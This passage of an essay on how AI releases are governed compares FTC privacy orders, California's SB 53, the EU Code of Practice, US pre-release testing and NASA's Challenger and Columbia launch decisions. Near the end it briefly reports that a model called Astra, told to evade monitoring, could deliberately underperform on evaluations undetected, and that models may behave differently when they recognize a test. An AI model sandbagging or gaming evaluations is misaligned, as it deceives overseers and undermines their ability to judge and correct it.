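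Each quarter, Zuckerberg certifies that the program works, but he doesn't certify that any individual product is safe. He may rely solely on his own knowledge, certificates from knowledgeable staff, and summaries of the reviews and any material issues in incident reports. Meta has said that it reviews more than 1,000 products and features a month, so each certificate covers thousands of decisions that he can't have read. A false certificate exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, so he has good reason to make his staff sign what they tell him.

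The directors on the privacy committee also have unusual protection. Removing one for doing the committee's work in good faith takes two-thirds of the shareholder vote, and Zuckerberg holds only about 60%. This protection would not cover directors who opposed him on an AI launch. The order also does not give the committee or the assessor the power to stop a launch.

Facebook's *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) presented the settlement as a fundamental change in how the company builds products. Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the settlement because they thought it did little to change the company's incentives.

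### The orders on Google and Twitter

Google's order arose from Buzz, a social network it added to Gmail in 2010 that could publicly reveal whom a user emailed most. The 2011 settlement was the first in which the FTC required a company to run a comprehensive privacy program. Twitter paid $150 million, and its 2022 order followed the discovery that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security.

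| | Google, 2011 | Facebook, 2020 | Twitter, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a launch | The privacy program must address the risks of new products | A recorded privacy review of every new or modified product | A privacy and security assessment of new or modified products that use personal data |
| Who certifies compliance | No regular certificate from an executive | The chief executive and compliance officers, every quarter and every year | A senior manager, every year |
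| Outside assessment | Every two years | Every two years | Every two years |
| Special board committee | None | Independent privacy committee | None |

The FTC wrote more detailed rules after companies broke simpler ones. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle a charge that it had broken an FTC order by misleading Safari users about tracking. The case concerned a false statement, which is easier to prove than a poor review.

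### Twitter Blue

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, five months after the new settlement. In early November, the company began selling the blue check mark that had shown that an account was genuine. Impostors bought check marks and posed as companies and celebrities, and Twitter paused sales within days. In the same week, its chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer resigned.

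In a September 2023 court filing, the government cited testimony from former employees that Twitter had released the new product so quickly that its security and privacy review did not follow the company's normal process. The witnesses spoke under oath, and the executives responsible for the reviews were in a good position to know. But the government chose which passages of testimony to include, and apparently no court has ruled on whether the launch broke the order.

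X replied that the FTC's investigation was biased and out of control. It accused the agency of pressing the outside assessor, Ernst & Young, to reach a critical conclusion. The government denied this. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee also accused the FTC of harassment, counting more than 350 demands for information in about three months. In November 2023, a judge refused to end the order or to excuse Musk from questioning.

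Some of those demands may have been excessive, but the order would have meant little if the FTC could not ask how the new owner was launching products. The case also shows the limit of such an order, because nobody in the company could make Musk wait for the required review, and investigators learned the details only from depositions afterward.

### The FTC's attempt to block launches at Meta

In May 2023, the FTC proposed barring Meta from launching new products or services until its outside assessor confirmed that the company's privacy program had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data*. The FTC also wanted to stop Meta from profiting from minors' data.

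The agency alleged that an evaluator had found "gaps and weaknesses" in the program. It also alleged that coding errors in the Messenger Kids app had let children communicate with people their parents had not approved. The errors dated from 2017 to 2019, before the 2020 order, so the evaluator's findings are more direct evidence of whether the compulsory reviews were working. However, finding gaps is also part of an evaluator's job.

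KSL's *Meta cannot delay FTC from reopening privacy probe, court says* reported that Meta denied misleading parents. In its formal reply, Meta said it had disclosed the Messenger Kids errors itself and argued that the 2019 settlement had already given the FTC more than the agency could have won in court. Meta also sued, claiming that the Constitution bars the agency from acting as both investigator and judge.

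Even FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who voted to open the case, questioned whether the proposed rules on minors were closely enough connected to the original order. According to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026), the government responds that Meta settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, with a court review afterward.

The proposed ban was also broad. A weakness in the handling of children's accounts could have delayed an unrelated WhatsApp feature, and a large company's privacy program nearly always has some weakness. A power to block only the affected product would have been easier to defend.

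The dispute was still in court in mid-2026. A judge ruled that he lacked jurisdiction to intervene, but an appeals court reversed him in May 2025, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Meta filed the last brief on May 7, 2026, and the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) listed no ruling by June 30. Meta's separate constitutional case was on hold. More than three years after the FTC proposed the ban, Meta could still launch products without the assessor's confirmation.

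### When software does the review

NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Under the old system, specialists had to approve a change before users got it.

Meta told NPR it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive said launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would increase the risks.

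The order's description of the review doesn't require a human reviewer, so the plan might comply. It could also improve the process if it left specialists more time for hard cases. The danger is that the software could fail to flag products that need a specialist. If Meta reviews 3,000 products a quarter and software handles 2,700 of them, an error rate of 1 in 100 would send 27 products a quarter to users without the specialist review they needed. The quarterly certificate could still be truthful, because Zuckerberg would have no reason to know about those errors.

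### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier AI developers. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they consider their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds for that decision or specify who makes it.

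A company must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. A six-week delay like that of the Grok 4 model card could now break the law, unless the company had published something else that met the requirement.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A company that claimed its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, as OpenAI did for Astra, could be liable if its own tests indicated otherwise, but probably not if it was honestly mistaken.

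Employees who work on the most serious safety risks can report them to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers, and the company may not punish them for it. They are protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The OpenAI testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off would probably not have been protected. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with directors at least quarterly, which may be too late to affect a launch.

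SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release. The attorney general can sue afterward for up to $1 million per violation, which is about what eight hours of delay would cost the company in the earlier example, at $20 million a week. The damage to a company's reputation might matter more. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

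### The EU Code of Practice

European law comes closer to regulating the decision to release a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

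A company that follows the safety chapter must define in advance the level of risk it will accept. Before putting a model on the market, it compares the evidence with that standard, leaving a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must explain its finding in writing, including the conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI adopted the same duty in its Frontier Governance Framework.

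The company normally sends its report to the EU's AI Office by the day of the launch, and the office does not have to approve it. In some cases the full report can arrive up to 15 business days (three weeks) after the launch, about as late as Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Under the code, the company must hold back an unacceptable model, and its own managers decide whether a model is unacceptable. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to undo a launch in the EU, unless the company has published the weights.

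Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that neither the act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. A careful company and a careless one could both write that their risk was acceptable. The written finding still has some value because the Commission can check whether a company applied its own standard.

### Government testing in the United States

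The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with it in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a further process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model dangerous mainly in biology might not qualify.

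The order describes all of this as voluntary, but ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department placed binding export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable them for every customer in the world. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* relays reports that Amazon had shown officials a way around the models' safeguards.

Fable 5 returned on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its filters. Mythos 5 returned only for some US organizations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic would also collaborate with the government on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. This appears to be the clearest case so far of an outsider reversing a frontier launch, and officials used an export law rather than an AI safety law to do it.

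### How GPT-5.6 was cleared

Less than two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. No US administration had previously asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred a different kind of release.

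CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on July 9. A White House official disputed this, saying no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

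The public does not know which tests GPT-5.6 had to pass, what score was good enough, or who in the government was satisfied. *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a TechCrunch article listed by the Georgetown research center CSET, examined this lack of transparency on the day of the launch and also covered Fable.

The official had a good legal case, because the executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a compulsory license. But the government still has powers under other laws, and it had just used one to take a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI could refuse the request, but it had to consider that the Commerce Department might respond with export controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the process may have created an approval regime in practice, with obscure and seemingly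 arbitrary standards.

Sam Altman was more positive, telling Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026) that the review of Astra in the weeks before its September launch had been a "productive process". He noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He expected such cooperation to become more important as models improved. His remarks don't show whether the government asked for any changes to Astra or how long it had the model.

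### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August 2026 and decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. The administration has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those concerns apply less strongly to the rules on who decides and by when.

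Some details have come out anyway. Coleman writes that the framework excludes open-weight models and encourages companies to share other models as close as possible to their public release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that Chinese open-weight models are among those that worry Washington most. Some firms that work with open weights also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

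During the 30 days, the framework reportedly limits employees' access to the model under review. If this applies to the developer's own testers, they could lose access just before launch, when they would normally be finishing their work. The government review could then reduce the company's own testing unless the company allowed time for both.

A government could require tests before a launch without having the power to block it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not stop the launch. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the rule's strength would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

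Congress had not passed a basic framework for advanced AI by early September 2026. Altman told Axios that he had expected one after he first testified to lawmakers in 2023. He thought the technology was moving too fast for lawmakers to know how to regulate it without slowing innovation.

### What carries over from privacy to AI

The duty to keep records would work well for frontier AI labs. A lab releases far fewer models than Meta releases features, so it could keep a full record of each decision. A rule modeled on the Privacy Review Statement would have required OpenAI to write down which safeguards it considered for Astra and why it left some out. The AI rule should also cover models the company cancels, so that an auditor could learn how often reviewers stop a release.

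A named signatory would also help, because outsiders still don't know who accepted the residual risk for Astra. But the signature would have to come before the launch and apply to one model. Facebook's certificates are due within 45 days after a quarter ends. On that schedule, OpenAI could have waited until November 14 to certify the quarter in which it released Astra, three days before it published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

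The assessor's independence would also be worth copying, especially the right to see all relevant material and the protection from removal by managers. Reports every two years would be too infrequent, because a company would release and replace several generations of models between them. An assessor on that schedule could still examine how the company makes decisions in general.

Privacy reviewers also have an easier job than AI testers, because they can find out what data a product collects, who receives it and whether users agreed. AI testers may not discover everything a model can do. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A certificate that staff followed the testing procedure would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a photo-sharing feature.

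The FTC's method of enforcement also fits AI poorly. The agency imposed its orders after companies had misled users, and it can seek penalties if they do so again. That can work when a company misuses phone numbers, because the practice can stop and the fine can make the next company more careful. It helps much less when a released model has already helped someone carry out a deadly attack. To address that risk, someone needs the power to stop a particular launch. The FTC's orders on Google, Facebook and Twitter gave nobody that power, but OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general give it to a committee of OpenAI's own board.

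## NASA's flight readiness reviews and the Challenger decision

Before every space shuttle flight, NASA held a series of formal reviews in which several officials and contractors could stop the launch. None of them stopped Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers and usually called the Rogers Commission, took testimony from the people involved and reconstructed the decision almost hour by hour, creating a public record more detailed than any that exists for an AI release.

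### Four levels of certification

The flight readiness review worked from the bottom up, with each level certifying to the next that its part of the shuttle was ready.

| Level | Who certified or decided | For Challenger's boosters |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, in writing | Morton Thiokol, in Utah |
| III | Project managers at NASA's centers | Lawrence Mulloy, at the Marshall center in Alabama |
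| II | The shuttle program manager | Arnold Aldrich, at the Johnson center in Houston |
| I | The head of space flight at headquarters | Jesse Moore |

Moore chaired the last review about two weeks before a launch. A management team took charge 48 hours before liftoff and met the day before launch to settle any open issues. Officials encouraged people to report new problems up to the moment of launch.

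NASA followed these steps for Challenger, but none of the several inches of paperwork mentioned the O-rings, the pairs of rubber rings that were meant to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints between booster segments. Since 1982, NASA had rated these joints "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and that their failure could destroy the shuttle. Gas had already damaged the rings or leaked past them on several flights.

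The Presidential Commission found several reasons why the problem had not reached top officials. Until 1983, Level III had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to Level II. NASA then dropped most of that requirement to streamline a program it now considered operational. Project managers still had to report launch constraints, which are safety problems serious enough to justify not launching. Marshall put one on the boosters in July 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row, but did not tell Aldrich or Moore.

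Briefings also lost detail as they moved up the review levels. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing for a Marshall review warned that cold made leaks more likely. At Level I, it had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature. That December, Thiokol asked Marshall to mark the unsolved O-ring problem as closed in the tracking system. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Presidential Commission that he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it."

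Safety staff were in a poor position to notice problems. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the quality office reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

### The night of January 27

Crosswinds forced NASA to postpone the launch from January 27 to the next morning. When managers asked whether anything would prevent a launch at the new time, nobody mentioned a problem with the boosters. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. They feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings and keep them from sealing the joints quickly enough. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick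 into a crack instead of a sponge.

In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested a delay. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood this as a recommendation and thought Aldrich should know. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed an answer, and decided not to take it to Level II.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people from NASA and Thiokol. Nobody thought to invite the safety staff. The engineers described the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, when the rings were at about 53°F and hot gas got past the first ring in two joints, turning the grease behind it jet black. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F because nobody knew how the rings would behave at lower temperatures. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, said he could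 not recommend a launch either.

NASA's managers challenged the advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy argued that the second ring would hold if the first did not. He also objected to adding a launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without it, and said that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the contractor's advice but would not launch against it.

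Hardy's last remark meant that Thiokol could in effect stop the launch by repeating its recommendation. Instead, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the company's private caucus lasted about half an hour.

Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they felt no one was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

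Kilminster rejoined the call at about 11 p.m. He said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and read out the case for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, who also stayed silent, thought he had already given his view and that managers were entitled to decide. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

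Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, but the managers there told him it was not his concern. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so he considered the issue a Level III matter that had been resolved at his level.

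Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection, and Thomas said they would not have launched if they had. On the morning of the launch, an ice inspection team measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster but did not report it because no rule set a limit for surface temperature. The Presidential Commission traced the accident to failed seals in a lower joint of that booster.

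### Who had to prove what

In an ordinary readiness review, Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready, and NASA looked for weaknesses in the argument. Lund testified that the roles switched that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Since October, he had been trying to get more data on how well the rings sprang back.

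This reversal mattered because the evidence was weak. Inconclusive data are reason enough to delay a launch when NASA has to show that it is safe, but not when the engineers have to show that it is unsafe.

The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, also raised a concern, telling NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch tower. NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal. The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but criticized NASA for seeming to require the company to prove that launching was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident.

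Some participants denied that the burden of proof had moved. Russell said the call felt very much like a flight readiness review, and Hardy said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, answered that the boosters were certified only down to 40°F, so a colder launch was already riskier. In their view, NASA could have found Challenger ready only by assuming the flight would succeed unless someone proved it would fail.

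Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the 40°F limit did not depend on his memory. Mulloy took the limit to mean the average temperature of the propellant, which was still about 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold, while the thin O-rings would get cold.

### The flights left out of the comparison

On the night before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of flights on which the O-rings had shown damage. There were seven, spread between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The comparison left out the flights without damage, and those reveal the pattern, as the Presidential Commission showed:

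| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm flights was chosen after seeing the results. Still, a list of only the damaged flights could not have shown the difference between cold and warm flights, because it doesn't show how often cold flights came back undamaged.

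The graphics expert Edward Tufte blamed the engineers, arguing that a single graph of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers did not have most of the temperatures, although they had tried to get them. The engineers also worried less about how much of an O-ring the gas burned away than about whether the ring sealed at all. By that measure, the 75°F flight did not undermine their case against launching in the cold, since the soot that got past the ring was light gray and covered a much smaller part of the joint than on the 53°F flight.

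Both criticisms can be partly right. The thirteen charts presented the argument poorly, but NASA had the records, and its own quality staff should have compiled them. Marshall's quality director later said that once someone compiled them, "the data just jumps off the page".

In 1989, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used those records to estimate the risk of a cold launch, drawing on 23 earlier flights with six joints each, or 138 observations. They fitted a logistic regression, ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt, where p is the chance that a joint's first ring is damaged and t is the temperature. They then estimated how often such damage would lead to a complete failure of a joint. The estimated chance of a catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Taken at face value, with seven people aboard, waiting until it was 60°F would have saved 0.11 × 7 = 0.77 expected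 lives.

No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F extrapolates 22 degrees beyond the data. Draper (1995) tested how much the estimate depended on the choice of model by combining six models. The analysis assigned a probability of only 0.5% to the model in which temperature had no effect. The other five fitted past flights about equally well but gave different estimates at 31°F. Combining the models left the average estimated probability of damage to a joint's first ring at 88% but widened the 90% range from 50–100% to 33–100%.

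Draper found that this extra uncertainty strengthened the case for waiting, because it made it even more likely that the risk of a catastrophe was above any level NASA could reasonably accept. But a manager who demanded proof of danger could have used the same wide range as a reason to launch.

### Misconduct or mistake

The commission put much of the blame on managers. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. It also described unrelenting pressure from an accelerating flight schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission saw the disaster as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

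The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident resulted "from mistake, not misconduct", and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", and she expected to find the same. When she read the original documents, she found that NASA had a clear procedure and had consistently followed it.

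Whenever a shuttle came back with a damaged O-ring, engineers studied the damage and managers formally accepted the risk. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm their judgment. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design, which allowed no erosion.

By March 1984, Marshall was accepting up to 0.090 inches of O-ring erosion because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in another type of joint lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the latest predicted maximum. NASA tried to fix the problem by testing the joints at higher pressure before launch, but the test blew holes in the protective putty and probably made the erosion worse.

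The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had gotten away with the last flight. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, counters that nobody was playing roulette, because the analysis and the safe returns had convinced both engineers and managers. That explains their confidence, but the safe returns were weak evidence. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have a 38% chance of happening (0.96²⁴).

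Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan portrays the launch as routine work by administrators following bureaucratic habits, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Marshall did not tell Level II about the launch constraint, although NASA's rules required it to, and this supports Allinson. But Mulloy's defense fits Vaughan's account well, because he still believed when he testified that he had handled the matter at the right level.

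Vaughan's account seems more convincing for the years before the launch, and the commission's for the night before it. Habit can explain why Marshall tolerated O-ring erosion, but it doesn't explain as well why Thiokol's managers changed their advice in half an hour with no new test results.

The disagreement matters for regulation. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), argues that penalties deter people who weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the consequences of getting caught, but do much less to deter people who no longer see that they are breaking one. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed that people had carefully weighed the likely gains and losses. If AI executives come to accept a risk without seeing that they are breaking a rule, even fines much larger than California's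 may have little effect on them.

### Columbia and the call for an independent authority

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA now treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. Columbia broke apart on its return on February 1, killing another crew of seven.

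The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organization and culture as much weight as the foam strike in explaining the accident. It found that engineers had to prove that a situation was unsafe, as they had before Challenger. Vaughan contributed to the investigation, so its agreement with her theory is not fully independent support, though the parallels between the two accidents are easy to see without her analysis.

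The board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the technical standards and decide what counted as an anomaly, and it alone could waive requirements. Had it existed in 1985, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times.

### How NASA handles dissent now

NASA has since given its engineering, safety and medical officials lines of authority separate from those of program managers. Someone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent and appeal all the way to NASA's administrator.

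In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station, but it leaked helium and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could safely bring them home. NASA's engineers could not agree on how the thrusters would behave, and in August the agency decided to send the capsule back empty. Administrator Bill Nelson referred to Challenger and Columbia when he explained the decision.

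This time, NASA treated uncertainty as a reason not to fly the crew home on Starliner. The capsule landed safely without them in September 2024, but that does not show that NASA was wrong, just as 24 safe shuttle flights did not show that the O-rings were sound. NASA could also say no more easily because the astronauts could return in a SpaceX capsule, as they did in March 2025. An AI company with another model to sell has a similar advantage. Still, in 2026 NASA classified the Starliner flight as a mishap of the most serious type and criticized its own leadership and decision-making.

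NASA heard objections to the heat shield on Artemis II, the first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972, and went ahead with the mission. The shield on the uncrewed Artemis I had lost chunks of charred material in 2022. After investigating, NASA kept the same type of shield for Artemis II and changed the capsule's path back through the atmosphere to reduce the stress on the shield. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, publicly opposed this plan. In January 2026, Administrator Jared Isaacman invited him to question NASA's engineers about the data, with reporters present.

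Camarda was not persuaded, but his dissent did not stop Artemis II, which flew and returned safely that April. The administrator had heard Camarda's objection directly from him, whereas in 1986 Moore never heard Thiokol's objection.

### What carries over to AI releases

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), arguing that companies come to trust unreliable models because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. He was writing mainly about security in everyday use, but the standards in a release review can slip in the same way. OpenAI compared the GPT-6.2 models with GPT-6 Astra on many alignment tests. If each model only has to be about as honest as the last, honesty could decline slowly without any model failing its review.

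Frequent launches could speed up that drift, since a lab may release more models in a year than the shuttle program had flights. With more launches to study, the lab could also find the kind of pattern NASA missed, but only if it keeps records of testers' doubts about launches that went well.

Many AI launches can also be partly undone. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 GPT-4o update within days, while nobody could stop Challenger's launch after the boosters ignited. A company can therefore reasonably accept less proof before changing a chatbot's tone than before publishing a model's weights, which it cannot recall.

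Helen Toner has said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry." Thiokol's engineers could name a cause, a mechanism and a limit of 53°F, but AI testers often can't say which conditions will make a model misbehave, and a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. This uncertainty makes NASA's certificates hard to copy and the burden of proof more important, because testers will more often have to say that they don't know.

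Competition does not justify withholding a warning from the person who decides whether to release a model, even though a release can add less risk if a rival's similar model is already available. Challenger differed in this respect, because another country's rocket would not have made the shuttle's seals less dangerous.

Of the Challenger lessons, those about reporting apply most directly to AI labs. When a Google manager removed two reviewers' recommendation to block Bard, the effect was much like cutting 18 pages to one chart.

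Formal power to stop a launch is not enough by itself. Thiokol had an effective veto but gave it up within about an hour when NASA, its customer, pushed back. An AI safety committee with a veto could do the same if it depends on the chief executive's goodwill. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto and can only advise.

The way a company asks for objections can help bring them out. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and silence was enough for the launch to go ahead. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the commission, said that in the launch conferences he knew, people had to answer "go" or "no-go", and "maybe" did not count. An AI company could require the same of each head of testing and treat "we can't tell" as a no. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but its doubt led to stronger safeguards rather than a delay.
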